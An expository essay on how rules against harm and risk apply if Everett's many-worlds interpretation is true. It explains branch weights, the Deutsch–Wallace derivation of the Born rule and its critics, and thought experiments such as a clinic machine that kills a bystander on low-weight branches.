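# Counting harm across branches in many-worlds quantum mechanics

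## Branches, weights and rules against harm

The many-worlds interpretation is a way of understanding quantum mechanics, the theory physicists use to describe atoms, light and, in principle, everything made of them. The American physicist Hugh Everett published it in 1957. On his view, when a quantum event has several possible outcomes, all of them happen, each in its own part of reality, called a branch. If someone watches a radioactive atom and sees it decay, an equally real counterpart in another branch sees it stay intact.

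Most philosophical writing about Everett asks whether he was right, not what would follow for ethics if he was. People ordinarily distinguish harming someone from only putting them at risk. A driver who speeds past a school and hits nobody has done wrong, but few people would consider this as bad as killing a child. If Everett was right, there may well be a branch on which the same driver killed a child that morning. People developed rules against harming, killing and endangering others without considering such branches, and it is not obvious how to interpret those rules once an agent does.

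### Superposition and the trouble with measurement

In classical physics, a particle's position and momentum describe it completely. In quantum mechanics, a particle instead has a quantum state, which assigns a number, called an amplitude, to each possible result of a measurement. When several results have nonzero amplitudes, the particle is in a superposition of them. Physicists calculate the probability of a result by squaring the size of its amplitude, which is known as the Born rule.

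Both parts of a superposition affect the result of an experiment, so a superposition is more than ignorance about which one place a particle is in. The philosopher of physics David Wallace (2026) explains this in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* with an experiment in which carbon atoms fly at a barrier with two thin slits and land on a screen behind it. If every atom simply went through one slit or the other, the chance of landing at a given point would be the chance of getting there through the first slit plus the chance through the second. Suppose the amplitude for reaching some point is 0.1 through either slit. Squaring it gives a chance of 0.01 for each slit alone, so the ignorance reading predicts a total of 0.02. But the amplitudes add before they are squared, so the total amplitude is 0.2 and the chance is 0.04. At another point the amplitudes might be 0.1 and −0.1, which add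 to zero, so no atoms arrive there, though some would if the experimenter covered either slit. This reinforcing and cancelling is called interference, and laboratories routinely observe it.

Superposition may not seem troubling when it concerns only atoms, but it becomes a problem with measurement. The Schrödinger equation, which governs how a quantum state changes over time, is deterministic, and it spreads superpositions from particles to the devices that measure them. If a device measures a particle in a superposition of left and right, the equation yields a device in a superposition of reading "left" and reading "right". Erwin Schrödinger imagined a device that kills a cat if it finds the particle on the left. The equation then yields a cat in a superposition of alive and dead, which nobody has ever seen.

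Many textbooks deal with this by adding a collapse, in which the state jumps to a single result when a measurement is made, with the probability given by the Born rule. But measuring devices are also made of atoms, and Wallace describes measurement in modern physics as one more physical process, with no point at which a different law takes over. He says working physicists treat the quantum state of an atom as a description of something real and the quantum state of a cat as a summary of their ignorance, without worrying about the contradiction.

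Some physicists and philosophers would rather change the theory, either by adding hidden variables that fix the result in advance or by making collapse a real physical process. Wallace objects that nobody has satisfactorily extended these proposals to quantum field theory, on which most of the confirmed predictions depend. Wallace, a leading defender of Everett's interpretation, concludes that it is the only way to understand present physics, which is a stronger claim than most physicists would accept.

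### Everett's answer

Everett kept the Schrödinger equation, dropped the collapse, and asked what a person who looked at the cat would actually see. His argument needs two dull facts. A person who looks at a live cat ends up seeing a live cat, and a person who looks at a dead one ends up seeing a dead one. The equation is linear, meaning that it acts on each term of a superposition separately. So if the cat has amplitude α for being alive and β for being dead, the person who looks ends up in the state

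α (cat alive, person sees a live cat) + β (cat dead, person sees a dead cat).

In that state there are two versions of the person. Each has an ordinary experience, and neither sees a blurred or half-dead cat. If they tell a friend, there will be two versions of the friend too.

Decoherence keeps the two terms from interfering the way the two routes to the screen did. Air molecules and light bounce off a standing cat differently from a collapsed one, so the surroundings soon carry a record of which it is. Wallace (2011), in *Decoherence and Ontology*, requires that the states of the surroundings that go with different results be almost perfectly distinguishable (mathematically, their overlap must be close to zero) and that the recording happen much faster than the object itself changes. Interference is proportional to that overlap. Once the overlap has gone, the extra 0.02 in the slit example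 disappears too, and each term develops as though the other did not exist. A term that meets this condition is called a branch.

Branches appear nowhere in the basic equations, so critics said that Everett had added them without justification. Wallace replies that tigers do not appear in the equations either. A tiger is a pattern in the behaviour of a vast number of atoms, and he counts it as real because a theory that mentions tigers can explain and predict so much. He thinks branches pass the same test. Their edges are blurred, though, because decoherence has no exact moment of completion and how finely to sort the outcomes is partly up to whoever describes them. A description with 100 branches can turn into one with 10,000 at a finer scale, and Wallace concludes that there is not even an approximate fact about how many there are. Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *David Wallace on the many-worlds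 theory of quantum mechanics and its implications*, also asked him about the number of branches, and he compared counting them to counting clouds on a cloudy day, when zero is wrong but many other answers would do.

People in other branches are no less real because the number of branches is imprecise. In *Many-Worlds and Schrödinger's First Quantum Theory*, Allori, Goldstein and colleagues (2009) work with a variant of the interpretation in which matter from every world is spread through the same space, which they compare to a badly tuned television showing several channels at once. Each world develops independently. People in the other worlds seem like ghosts to us, they write, but "the ghosts are as real as we are".

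### Branch weight

A branch's weight is the square of its amplitude. Suppose a physicist measures an electron's spin, which can come out "up" or "down", and the amplitudes are 0.6 for up and 0.8 for down. The weights are then 0.36 and 0.64, which sum to 1, as the weights always do. PBS's *Does Many Worlds Explain Quantum Probabilities* pictures the quantum state as an arrow of fixed length, and the amplitudes as how far it reaches along each direction. By Pythagoras, the squares of the amplitudes add up to the square of the arrow's length, which physicists set at 1. The Schrödinger equation turns the arrow without stretching it, so the sum stays at 1.

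If the physicist on the "down" branch then runs a second measurement whose two results have equal weight, that branch's weight of 0.64 splits equally between two new branches. There are now three branches, with weights of 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32. The total is still 1, because splitting only divides the existing weight.

The physicist Sean Carroll (2021), in *Energy Conservation and Non-Conservation in Quantum Mechanics*, uses the same weighting to answer the question of where the energy for all the new worlds comes from. The total energy is an average over the branches, with each branch counted in proportion to its weight. As branches split, they get "thinner", in Carroll's word, and their weights fall by just enough to keep the total constant. When Wiblin and Harris asked Wallace whether the world grows or divides into ever finer threads, he preferred the threads but warned that both descriptions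 are a little metaphorical.

Carroll points out that people cannot learn the amplitude of their own branch, since every star and table around them has its usual energy. Lev Vaidman, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002), calls the weight of a world its "measure of existence" and adds that he would see the same brightness around him however tiny his own measure was. A burn on a branch of weight 0.0001 therefore hurts the person who has it exactly as much as the same burn on a branch of weight 0.9. Much of the ethics depends on the separate question of whether an agent should give the two burns equal importance when deciding what to do.

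In a theory with a single world, 0.36 is the probability that the spin comes out up. In Everett's theory, the spin comes out both up and down, and Vaidman notes that a physicist who knows the quantum state beforehand already knows everything relevant. Defenders of Everett's theory have still tried to derive the Born rule by asking how a rational person would bet.

### What differs from one branch to another

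Wallace told Wiblin and Harris that whatever has a quantum probability above zero happens on some branch. This is narrower than the claim, often made in popular accounts, that everything imaginable happens somewhere. If someone rolls a die a million times, it lands on six every time on some branch. But nobody flies like Superman on any branch, because that is physically impossible.

He named three things that make branches diverge. The rarest is quantum experiments run by physicists in laboratories. The second is natural processes that magnify microscopic events. A fluorescent tube flickers differently on different branches, and a cosmic ray that sets off a cancer on one branch misses the cell on another. The third, which he thought the most important, is chaos. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny initial differences grow into large ones, so quantum differences far too small to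 see fairly soon make the difference between a storm and a clear day. The course of evolution probably varies between branches for the same reason.

Wallace treated reasoned decisions differently. He thought there was no branch on which he had decided to shoot someone that morning, because he is not the kind of person who does that and the brain does not seem to work as a randomizer. A whim, such as putting on a blue shirt instead of a white one, might come down to quantum chance. He admitted that this was partly a guess about how psychology and the philosophy of mind will turn out. He also allowed that, on branches of extremely small weight, his neurons might all misfire so that his arm moved and pulled a trigger. The victim would be harmed just as much, but he would call the movement a muscular spasm and not a decision.

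If that is right, decent people need not think they are murderers on other branches. The worry applies to outcomes that people leave to chance. Wallace gives the example of someone who once drove home drunk without incident but killed somebody on other branches.

Being unsure of a result does not by itself mean that the branches differ. If a pharmacist filled an unlabelled bottle yesterday with either medicine or poison, a patient may put the chances at fifty-fifty, but all the branches that form from now on contain the same bottle with the same contents. Branch weight matches a person's estimate of a risk only where the risk comes from quantum chance and the person knows the odds.

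### How many physicists accept it

Many worlds is a minority view with a solid following. *What Does Quantum Mechanics Say About Reality?* (Gibney, 2025) reports a survey in which the journal *Nature* e-mailed more than 15,000 researchers and received just over 1,100 replies. Of those who replied, 15% favoured many worlds and 17% favoured views that take the quantum state to be only information. Another 36% favoured the Copenhagen interpretation, on which a particle has no definite properties until someone measures it. Only 24% thought their favoured interpretation was actually correct.

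Afshordi, Halper and colleagues (2026) report in *Big Mysteries Survey* on an open online poll run by the American Physical Society's magazine, which drew 1,675 responses. Copenhagen received 35.7% and many worlds 11%, less than either "no opinion" or "other". *Has Anything Changed?* (2025), a review of such polls, includes one from 2016 in which 39% of 149 physicists chose Copenhagen and 6% chose many worlds. The samples and questions differ too much to show whether support has grown steadily. The figures do suggest that Wallace was generous when he told Wiblin and Harris that many worlds was probably about level with Copenhagen among physicists. He called it "a respected minority position" among philosophers of physics, which sounds about right for both groups. The ethical question is worth asking with this much support, but the support is far too low to treat any answer as unconditional.

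### The clinic machine

In a hypothetical case, a clinic owns a machine that relieves the pain of 10,000 people each time the operator switches it on. The machine contains a radioactive atom that may decay during the run. If it does, a flaw causes the machine to kill one bystander, who had nothing to gain from the treatment. The amplitude for decay is about 0.0316 and the amplitude for no decay is about 0.9995, so the fatal branches have a total weight of 1 in 1,000. The 10,000 people get relief whether or not the atom decays. The operator knows all this and cannot move the bystander.

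If there is only one world, the operator imposes a 1 in 1,000 risk of death on the bystander, who will probably be unharmed. Most people accept that some risks to some people are permissible for a large enough benefit, as with roads. If there are many worlds, it is certain that a bystander dies on some branches and is unharmed on the others, and the operator knows this before touching the switch.

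How much this matters depends on the operator's moral rule. A side constraint forbids a kind of act, such as killing, even when the act would produce more good overall. If there is only one world, an operator who accepts a side constraint against killing can say that switching on the machine only risks a death. If many-worlds is true, someone will die in some branch, so that defense seems weaker. Another operator may accept aggregation, which means adding up gains and losses across people, so that many small benefits can outweigh one large harm. If that operator thinks relief for 10,000 people would justify even a certain death in a single world, learning that many-worlds is true is unlikely to change the verdict. An operator who thinks no amount of pain relief could justify a death has more reason to worry.

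Moral philosophers also disagree about whether to judge a risk ex ante, by the chances each person faces beforehand, or ex post, by how the people affected end up. Ex ante, the bystander's chance of dying is small. Ex post, there will most likely be no victim to whom the operator must justify the risk if there is only one world, but if there are many, there will always be a victim on some branch, which the operator's later self will most likely never see.

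The phrase "later self" is too simple, because the operator and the bystander each have several successors, the people on different branches who continue someone from before the branching. Lev Vaidman, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that it is meaningless for him to ask which of the many Levs of 2030 he will be, because he will correspond to them all. Wallace (2005), in the unpublished paper *Three kinds of branching universe*, frames the choices of someone about to branch as a problem of balancing the interests of several descendants. The operator has to do this on another person's behalf. Just after the run, the bystander has living successors on branches of total weight 0.999 and none on the rest. Whether that amounts to killing the bystander in the full sense depends partly on theories of personal identity.

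The machine is an unusually simple case because all its danger comes from one atom. Driving to work on a wet morning is more complicated, but it also leads to branches on which somebody dies, and so does picking up a kitchen knife, given Wallace's misfiring neurons. A rule against doing anything that kills someone on some branch would forbid almost every act. A rule that permits driving to work but forbids murder has to take the branches' weights into account. Physics supplies those weights but doesn't settle how an agent should use them.

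## Why branch weight is used like probability in decisions

Most defenders of many-worlds think an agent should treat a branch's weight as a probability when making decisions. On this view, a disaster on branches with a total weight of 0.01 should count as much as a 1 in 100 chance of the same disaster in a single world. In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch argued that rationality requires this, so the theory doesn't need it as an extra assumption. Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, made the argument mathematically rigorous, and the result is now called the Deutsch–Wallace theorem.

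The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *On the Everettian epistemic problem*, separates two problems for a theory with branches but no weights. The practical problem is how to choose. Someone who must pick between a disaster on the spin-up branch and one on the spin-down branch will produce a disaster branch either way, and without weights they have no grounds for preferring either. The epistemic problem is how an experiment could support a theory on which every possible result occurs somewhere. The theorem bears directly on the practical problem, which the clinic operator also faces.

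### Bets as physical processes

The agent in the proof accepts many worlds, knows the quantum state of their own branch and has to choose between bets. In each bet, someone prepares a particle, measures it and hands out payments that depend on the result. Decision theorists normally describe a bet as a list of possible outcomes, each with a probability. Wallace can describe it without probabilities, because preparing, measuring and paying are all physical processes that follow the Schrödinger equation. Together they make up one turn of the arrow that represents the quantum state (a unitary transformation). He calls each turn available to the agent an act.

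After an act, the agent has successors on several branches, and each successor has a reward, which is whatever the agent cares about on that branch. Two branches have the same reward if the agent doesn't mind which of them a successor is on, just as most people offered a million dollars don't mind the colour of the cheque. Rewards need not be money or concern the agent's own welfare. For the clinic's operator, "everyone treated and the bystander alive" is one reward and "everyone treated and the bystander dead" is another.

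The agent's preferences are a ranking of acts. The statistician Leonard Savage had already shown that, in a single world, an agent whose ranking meets certain conditions must behave as if they had given each outcome a probability and each reward a utility (a number for how good it is), and then chosen the act with the highest average utility. But his conditions leave the probabilities largely open. Someone can be 99% confident that an apparently fair coin will land heads without violating any of them. Deutsch and Wallace claim that in a branching universe only the branch weights can serve as the probabilities.

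### The axioms

Four of Wallace's axioms only ensure there are enough acts to compare. The agent can give any reward to all of their successors and can split a branch into parts of any chosen weights. They can also erase the record of how a reward came about, leaving only the reward. And if they can perform some act, they can perform any act sufficiently close to it.

Six more axioms constrain the agent's preferences. Ordering requires a consistent ranking, so an agent who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. Microstate indifference requires that the agent not care about microscopic details that don't affect anything they can recognise or control. Continuity requires that a preference for one act over another survive very small changes to either, because no physical agent can tell acts apart with unlimited precision. The other three axioms, diachronic consistency, branching indifference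 and state supervenience, are more controversial.

Diachronic consistency requires that if every successor of an agent would rather carry on in one way than another, the agent must also prefer, beforehand, the plan on which they do so. Wallace defends this by pointing out that acting takes time. Someone who asks a friend not to let them order a third glass of wine is in conflict with their later self, but people treat such cases as exceptions and don't usually consider them rational. In Everett's universe people branch constantly, trillions of times a second by Wallace's estimate, though he adds that any count is arbitrary. An agent in conflict with their successors at every branching could never carry out a plan.

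Branching indifference means that the agent doesn't care whether a measurement divides a branch further, as long as everyone's reward stays the same. Wallace thinks no agent could live by any other policy, because branching happens everywhere, nobody can control it, and there is no definite number of branches to care about.

State supervenience means that an agent's preferences depend only on the physical states that acts produce. If two procedures leave the agent's branch in exactly the same state, the agent must value them equally, even if people would describe the procedures differently.

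### From equal weights to thirds

Suppose a physicist prepares an electron with amplitude α for spin up and β for spin down, and offers Alice a choice of bets. The up bet pays her a prize if the result is up, and the down bet pays the same prize if the result is down. The bets produce these states:

Up bet: α (up, prize) + β (down, no prize)

Down bet: α (up, no prize) + β (down, prize)

Now let every successor erase the record of the spin and keep only the prize or the lack of one:

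Up bet, erased: α (prize) + β (no prize)

Down bet, erased: β (prize) + α (no prize)

If α and β are equal, the erased states are identical, so by state supervenience Alice must be indifferent between the erased bets. Her successors don't care about the erasure, because it doesn't change their rewards. (Wallace uses branching indifference here, since an erasure might itself cause some branching.) By diachronic consistency, Alice doesn't care about it beforehand. Each original bet is therefore as good as its erased version, so the up and down bets are equally good. This conclusion comes from a symmetry in the physics, since swapping the prizes makes no difference once the records are erased, and it doesn't require assuming that branches of equal weight are equally probable.

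Unequal weights can be reduced to equal ones by splitting the larger branch. Suppose Alice takes a bet that pays a prize on a branch of weight 2/3 and nothing on a branch of weight 1/3. Her successor with the prize can run a further measurement with two equally weighted results, which splits the 2/3 branch into two branches of 1/3, both with the prize. Branching indifference means the successor doesn't mind the split, and diachronic consistency means Alice doesn't either. There are now three branches of weight 1/3, two of them with the prize, just as there would be if she had bet on a measurement with three equally weighted results and two of them paid out. She must therefore value the two bets equally, so the larger branch in the original bet counts for twice as much as the smaller one.

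The same subdivision works for any weights that are fractions, such as 0.36 and 0.64. But a weight such as 1/√2 is not a ratio of whole numbers, so no collection of equal slices adds up to it exactly. The physicist Howard Barnum, criticising a different derivation of the Born rule by Wojciech Zurek, asked what guaranteed that the rule would extend smoothly to these cases. *Summing to Uncertainty* (2026) raises the same question about Deutsch's proof but finds that it isn't a problem there, because Deutsch relied on a hidden assumption that rules out negative values. If nothing can count for less than zero, adding weight can never reduce a branch's importance. The value for 1/√2 must then lie between the values for fractions slightly below and above it, and these can be as close together as anyone likes.

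Wallace also proves that an agent can be indifferent to what happens on a branch only if the branch has zero weight. Suppose the clinic's operator didn't care what happened on a branch of weight 1 in 1,000. By the equal-weight argument, any other branch of that weight would matter just as little. But 1,000 such branches can make up the whole future, so the operator would have to be indifferent to everything.

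### The rule at the clinic

The theorem's final result is a rule for valuing acts:

value of an act = (weight of first reward × its utility) + (weight of second reward × its utility) + …

The utilities come from the agent's own preferences. Wallace gives a good reward utility 1 and a bad one utility 0, then places every reward in between by finding the mixture of the two that the agent considers equally good.

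At the clinic, the best outcome is that the machine runs and the bystander lives, which we give a utility of 1. The worst is that it runs and the bystander dies, which we give a utility of 0. Leaving the machine off has a utility somewhere in between, because 10,000 people stay in pain but nobody dies. The operator sets that utility by deciding how large the weight of the fatal branches would have to be before running the machine was no better than leaving it off. If the answer is 1 in 100, leaving it off has a utility of 0.99. The real machine kills on branches of weight 1 in 1,000, so running it has a value of 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.999, and this operator should switch it on. A more cautious operator might tolerate a weight of only 1 in 50,000. For them, leaving it off has a utility of 0.99998, which is higher than 0.999, so they should leave it off.

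Both operators satisfy every axiom. Someone in a single world with the same utilities and a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing the bystander would do the same calculation and make the same choice.

### What the weights measure

Decision theory usually deals with choice under uncertainty, but an operator who accepts many worlds and knows the branch weights seems to have nothing to be uncertain about. Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, argues that decision theory doesn't need uncertainty. She starts from Derek Parfit's claim that what matters in survival is the existence of later people with the right mental and causal connections to oneself. When someone branches, every successor has these connections to the original person, who therefore has the same reason to care about each successor that anyone has to care about a single future self. On her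 reading, the weights are a caring measure, meaning that they set how much to care about each successor.

In Greaves's example, someone can sign a form before a spin measurement. If they sign, their spin-up successor will have to eat olives, which they hate, and their spin-down successor will get chocolate. If they don't, neither successor gets anything. If chocolate is as much better than nothing as olives are worse, they should sign when the spin-down branch has the greater weight. On her account, they do so because they care more about the successor on that branch. She would say of low-weight successors that "there is less of them", not that they are less real, since being real is all or nothing. She also allows that the relation that comes in degrees might hold between whole branches as well as between one person's earlier and later stages, so that caring according to weight isn't just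 a matter of self-interest. The operator needs this broader version because the person who dies is somebody else.

Simon Saunders, a philosopher of physics, argues that Alice should be uncertain before a spin measurement about which result she will see. She can't expect oblivion, because having two successors isn't death. She can't expect to see both results, because neither successor sees both. So she should expect to see one of them and be unsure which. Greaves replies that Alice knows she will see up and also knows she will see down, and should expect each. In Greaves's view, there is no further fact about which successor Alice will "really" become, so she isn't ignorant of anything. The physicist Adrian Kent, a critic of the whole programme, makes a similar point in *One world versus many* (2013): the equations describe one Alice before the measurement and two afterwards, and nothing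 in them corresponds to an earlier Alice who is going to see up.

Wallace (2005), in *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood*, accepts talk of branching with or without uncertainty and thinks the Born rule is defensible either way. In her later paper on the epistemic problem, Greaves says that an argument closely related to Wallace's persuaded her to stop opposing talk of uncertainty, though she still thinks the theory doesn't need it.

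A less disputed kind of uncertainty, called self-locating uncertainty, arises after the branching. Once the machine has run, but before the operator looks at the bystander, each of the operator's successors is on a definite branch but doesn't know which one. Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll have tried to derive the Born rule from this uncertainty, as have Kelvin McQueen and Lev Vaidman. *Decoherence, Branching, and the Born Rule in a Mixed-State Everettian Multiverse* (2023) examines both attempts, along with Deutsch's proof, for a universe in a mixed state, which physicists normally use to express ignorance. The uncertainty comes too late to guide the operator's choice directly, but Greaves describes an argument that connects them. If a strategy will be rational after the run, and no relevant information arrives in between, it should be rational to adopt it beforehand. She thinks the argument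 works but obscures the real reason for the choice, which is that the agent cares about what happens to the successors, not about their brief uncertainty.

Which reading is right may not matter much to someone betting their own money, but it matters more for the operator. If the weights measure uncertainty, switching on the machine exposes the bystander to a risk. If they measure how much to care about each branch, an operator who switches it on knows that a bystander will die on some branches, and counts that death a thousandth as much as if it happened on every branch.

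### Doubts about the axioms

*Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) finds the formal proof mostly correct, though some details need fixing. Critics mainly deny that a rational agent has to accept its axioms.

Wallace's 2005 proof assumed what he called equivalence, roughly that an agent should consider events of equal weight equally likely. Jacques Mallah, in *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008), objects that this already amounts to the Born rule. If a branch can be divided into parts of equal weight, equivalence gives the Born rule's probabilities for all rational weights, and the decision theory is needed only for irrational ones. The proof would then be useful only if equivalence were easier to justify than the Born rule. Greaves had similarly complained that she could find no reason to accept equivalence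 that didn't depend on the Born rule for its appeal. The 2009 proof partly meets the objection by deriving equivalence from the axioms about erasure, branching and consistency, although anyone who doubted equivalence now has reason to examine those axioms more closely.

Branching indifference looks vulnerable. The 2018 *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* notes that the axiom's formal version doesn't mention branching, and that the proof also uses it, without a clear reason, to make agents indifferent to erasures. In arguing for the axiom, Wallace also assumes that rational action is possible in an Everettian universe and that branch counting is the only rival to the Born rule. Greaves doesn't think anyone has to accept the axioms behind Deutsch's proof. She accepts the Born rule as something close to a basic principle, partly because sensible alternatives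 are hard to construct.

David Albert, a philosopher of physics, constructed a deliberately silly alternative to using branch weight alone. On his "fatness" rule, an agent multiplies each branch's weight by their own body mass on that branch, because there is more of them where they are fatter. If two branches have equal weight, and the agent weighs 60 kilograms on one and 90 on the other, the rule gives the branches an importance of 0.4 and 0.6. Albert doesn't recommend the rule, but asks what makes it irrational, given that the agent can apply it consistently to any single choice.

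Wallace answers that the rule violates diachronic consistency. Albert's agent doesn't care about dieting in itself, but wants successors with good outcomes to gain weight and successors with bad outcomes to lose it. The successors don't share this preference, so the agent would have to hire minders to enforce the diets. This shows that the rule is a bad one to live by. Whether it shows more depends on how binding diachronic consistency is, and there are reasons to doubt that it is binding.

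*Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) finds that the diachronic consistency axiom mixes two ideas. Wallace's informal defence is that preferences shouldn't change halfway through a plan, which state supervenience already covers. The formal axiom also requires an agent to prefer an option for the branches taken together if every successor prefers it for their own branch. An agent who cares how outcomes are spread across branches will not accept this. Kent gives the example of someone who likes the idea of having one successor who is a king and another who is a beggar, while knowing that the beggar would gladly become a king. Kent also points out that people's values change over time, so real agents satisfy diachronic consistency only approximately.

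Kent admits that dropping the axiom has a drawback. He imagines an agent who ranks options by how their median successor fares. The agent is offered money for each second they spend in a radiation field that carries a small risk of death. They accept each second in turn, because the median successor survives it and gets paid. But they would refuse a single offer for a full hour if branches with more than half of the total weight ended in death. Kent replies that this case is unusual and that the median rule works well enough for separate decisions.

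Another objection is that the argument is circular. Decoherence makes the interference between branches tiny but not zero, and physicists usually ignore such small terms because a small amplitude means a small probability, which is the Born rule. The proof needs agents who place bets, and without branches there are no such agents, so Richard Dawid and Karim Thébault argued that it assumes its own conclusion. *Incoherent?* (2025) replies that the case for the emergence of branches doesn't need any interpretation of probability. If this reply fails, then, as Kent says, the proof yields the Born rule only because it already assumed it. *The Born Rule as the Unique Refinement-Stable Induced Weight* (2026) derives the weights from conditions on how they behave when the records of events are divided more finely, without any reference to choice or utility. This avoids the disputes about rationality,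 but the result doesn't establish what an agent should care about.

### Weights that guide nothing

Kent thinks the deeper problem is that a branch could have a weight that gives nobody a reason to do anything. He imagines technologically advanced beings who run simulated universes. Whenever an inhabitant presses a red button, the beings delete the universe and start several successors, identical except for a number printed on a tape. In one version, the successors have no weights, although the inhabitants believe they do. In another, the beings write a number in a remote part of each successor's sky. These numbers add up to 1, as weights should, but have no effect on anything. The inhabitants could bet consistently according to these numbers, but they would have no good reason to do so.

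He contrasts this with beings who create three successors with a 0 on the tape for every one with a 1. Weights of 3/4 and 1/4 would then have an obvious purpose, because they would be the proportions of people who get each result. Everettian weights are not proportions of people.

Kent uses a more complicated universe to answer the claim that the Born rule must be right because no other rule is workable. In this universe, the beings create an unknown number of successors for each result. The inhabitants would like to value all successors equally but can't, because they don't know how many there are. The numbers in the sky still add up conveniently, so betting by them is the only consistent policy that doesn't make a result's importance depend on how many successors get it. Kent concludes that a rule can be the only practical option without being rationally required.

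Quantum weights differ somewhat from the numbers in the sky in Kent's models, because amplitudes govern interference. But decoherence has suppressed that interference by the time anyone wins a prize or dies. Kent's models therefore still show that being able to use the weights consistently isn't by itself a reason to care about them.

According to Greaves, the philosopher David Papineau replies that ordinary probability faces the same problem. He asks what argument forces anyone to treat the chances of events in a single world as relevant to rational choice. Most people would rather run a 1 in 1,000 risk of killing someone than a 1 in 10 risk, because they fit their expectations to the known chances. Wallace points out that philosophers assume, rather than derive, the principle that expectations should match known chances. Demanding a proof only from supporters of many-worlds would therefore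 be a double standard.

Kent answers that one-world physicists could manage without fundamental probabilities. They could read the theory that a coin is fair as the claim that no description of the actual record of tosses is much shorter than the record itself. If 99% of the tosses came up heads, a much shorter description would exist and the theory would be wrong. Many-worlds theorists can't do the same, because on their view every possible record exists on some branch. But Kent's proposal concerns how to test theories, which is Greaves's epistemic problem, and it gives an operator in a single world no new reason to prefer the smaller risk. Papineau seems to be right about the practical problem, and an operator who uses branch weights is no less justified than one who uses chances.

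### What the theorem leaves to the agent

The theorem fixes the weights but puts few limits on the utilities. Greaves remarks that the agent "remains free to enjoy dancing in the rain". When the philosopher Huw Price objected on moral grounds to letting some successors suffer for the benefit of others, Wallace replied that an agent who agreed with him could give suffering a much lower utility. The axioms allow someone to do this after coming to believe in many worlds, though Wallace added that he didn't feel inclined to.

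The proof's limits matter for moral rules. An operator who would refuse to run the machine however small the weight of the fatal branches violates continuity. Wallace thinks the physical case for continuity is very strong, but he allows that the proof uses it mainly to rule out infinite utilities, and that a more elaborate version of the Born rule could accommodate them. An operator may also care whether a death was a killing or an accident. They can treat these as different rewards, but they can't make every such distinction, because the proof requires that agents can reach the same reward in different ways and not care which way they reach it. Wallace concedes that if every utility depended on how the outcome came about, decision theory would be unworkable, whether there is one world or many.

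The axioms also apply to only one person's preferences at a time. They require the operator to agree with the operator's own successors, without requiring anyone to consult the bystander. Any objections the bystander has to the machine change the calculation only if the operator already cares about them.

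## Whether harm in a low-weight branch matters less

A clinic operator who follows the theorem counts the bystander's death a thousandth as much as a death that happens on every branch, even though the death is no less complete on the branches where it happens.

The theorem makes weights a guide to bets, but treating them as a measure of how much somebody's suffering counts requires a further argument. Kent argues that guiding choices and testing theories are logically separate roles, so weights could play one without the other. Similarly, weights may play either role without measuring how much suffering counts. The philosopher Huw Price has argued that a low weight is not a good reason to discount a victim's suffering.

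### The reason for discounting an unlikely victim

Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions*, asks why people in a single world may discount unlikely victims. Suppose a man agrees to an operation with a small chance of leaving him legless, and it goes well. He has no duties to the legless man he might have become, because that man doesn't exist. Before the operation he was very confident of this, though not certain, and Price thinks great confidence differs from plain belief only in degree. So the man gave his legless self little thought because he believed, correctly, that no such person would exist. In a single world, how much people care about a possible victim reflects how confident they are that the victim will be real, which Price calls the Credence-Existence Link.

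If many-worlds is true, the legless man will exist on low-weight branches, and the patient knows it. His pain, Price writes, is "real pain, despite its weight". Someone who wants to discount that pain needs a quantity that affects decisions in the same way as confidence that the man won't exist, but is compatible with certainty that he will. Greaves offers her caring measure for this purpose, but Price doesn't think she has explained why it would be rational to care less about someone who will definitely suffer.

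If there is only one world, the operator at the clinic can switch on the machine believing that nobody will die, and will be right 999 times in 1,000. If there are many worlds, somebody dies on at least one branch every time, so it is always false that nobody will die on any branch.

Papineau replied to such critics that nobody can justify acting on chances in a single world either. Price disagrees. In his view a probability is a number for making decisions under uncertainty, so there is no mystery about why people use it that way. Similarly, people who draw a map with blue lines for drinking water need no further reason to follow those lines when they are thirsty. This explains why people act on the probabilities they accept, but not why someone who knows that an atom's chance of decaying is 1 in 1,000 should adopt that number as their own probability, which was a large part of Papineau's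 question. Price's point about existence is harder to answer. An operator in a single world who somehow learned that there was going to be a victim would stop discounting the death, and an operator who accepts many worlds already knows there will be one.

### Legless at Bondi

Price imagines that a shark bites off his right leg. A clinic offers to make a mirror-image copy of his left leg to replace it. He might lose the other leg or die under the anaesthetic, but agreeing seems reasonable if the chances are small. On the way there, he learns that the surgeons will actually copy his whole body in mirror image, remove the copy's good right leg and attach it to him. This will leave him with two legs and his twin with none. When the twin complains, the staff will hand him the consent form on which "he" accepted the risk.

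Price is much less happy with this procedure than with the first. He says it doesn't help to be certain that he would be the one with two legs, or to learn that the other ward is on a different branch with a very low weight. He accepts that he might lose these feelings if he fully understood probability in a branching universe, but he thinks somebody has to make that case.

Reactions to the example may partly reflect features other than branch weight. The surgeons use the twin as a source of parts when they take his leg, whereas an unlucky patient on another branch loses nothing to the lucky one. The body-cloning procedure also produces a legless man every time, while the first procedure carried only a small risk. Price restores the low weight at the end and reports that he feels no better, but by then the reader has already formed a view of the surgeons.

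In *Set Theory and Many Worlds*, Tappenden (2023) gives a version without the theft. A sick person accepts a treatment that depends on quantum processes, with a high probability of a cure and a low probability of leaving them much worse off. In a single world, they might take the risk a little anxiously. If they branch, the cured person can be sure that someone else is suffering because of the decision. Tappenden asks whether it is enough consolation that the sufferer also made the decision. He identifies branch weight with objective probability and is happy to ignore freak outcomes of tiny weight, so his unease doesn't come from doubts about the Born rule.

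### Fairness between successors

Price thinks a choice between sets of branches is a choice about how a group of people will fare. Maximising a weighted sum allows a heavy loss for one member of a group if enough others gain, however little each gains. Most people reject such trade-offs in other cases, such as pushing a heavy man off a bridge to stop a runaway tram and save several passengers. Price suggests that nobody should knowingly let any of their successors fall below some minimum merely to give the others a modest advantage. Unequal good luck bothers him less. An Everettian might happily play the lottery, since most of their successors would lose a trivial sum and one would be certain to win the jackpot.

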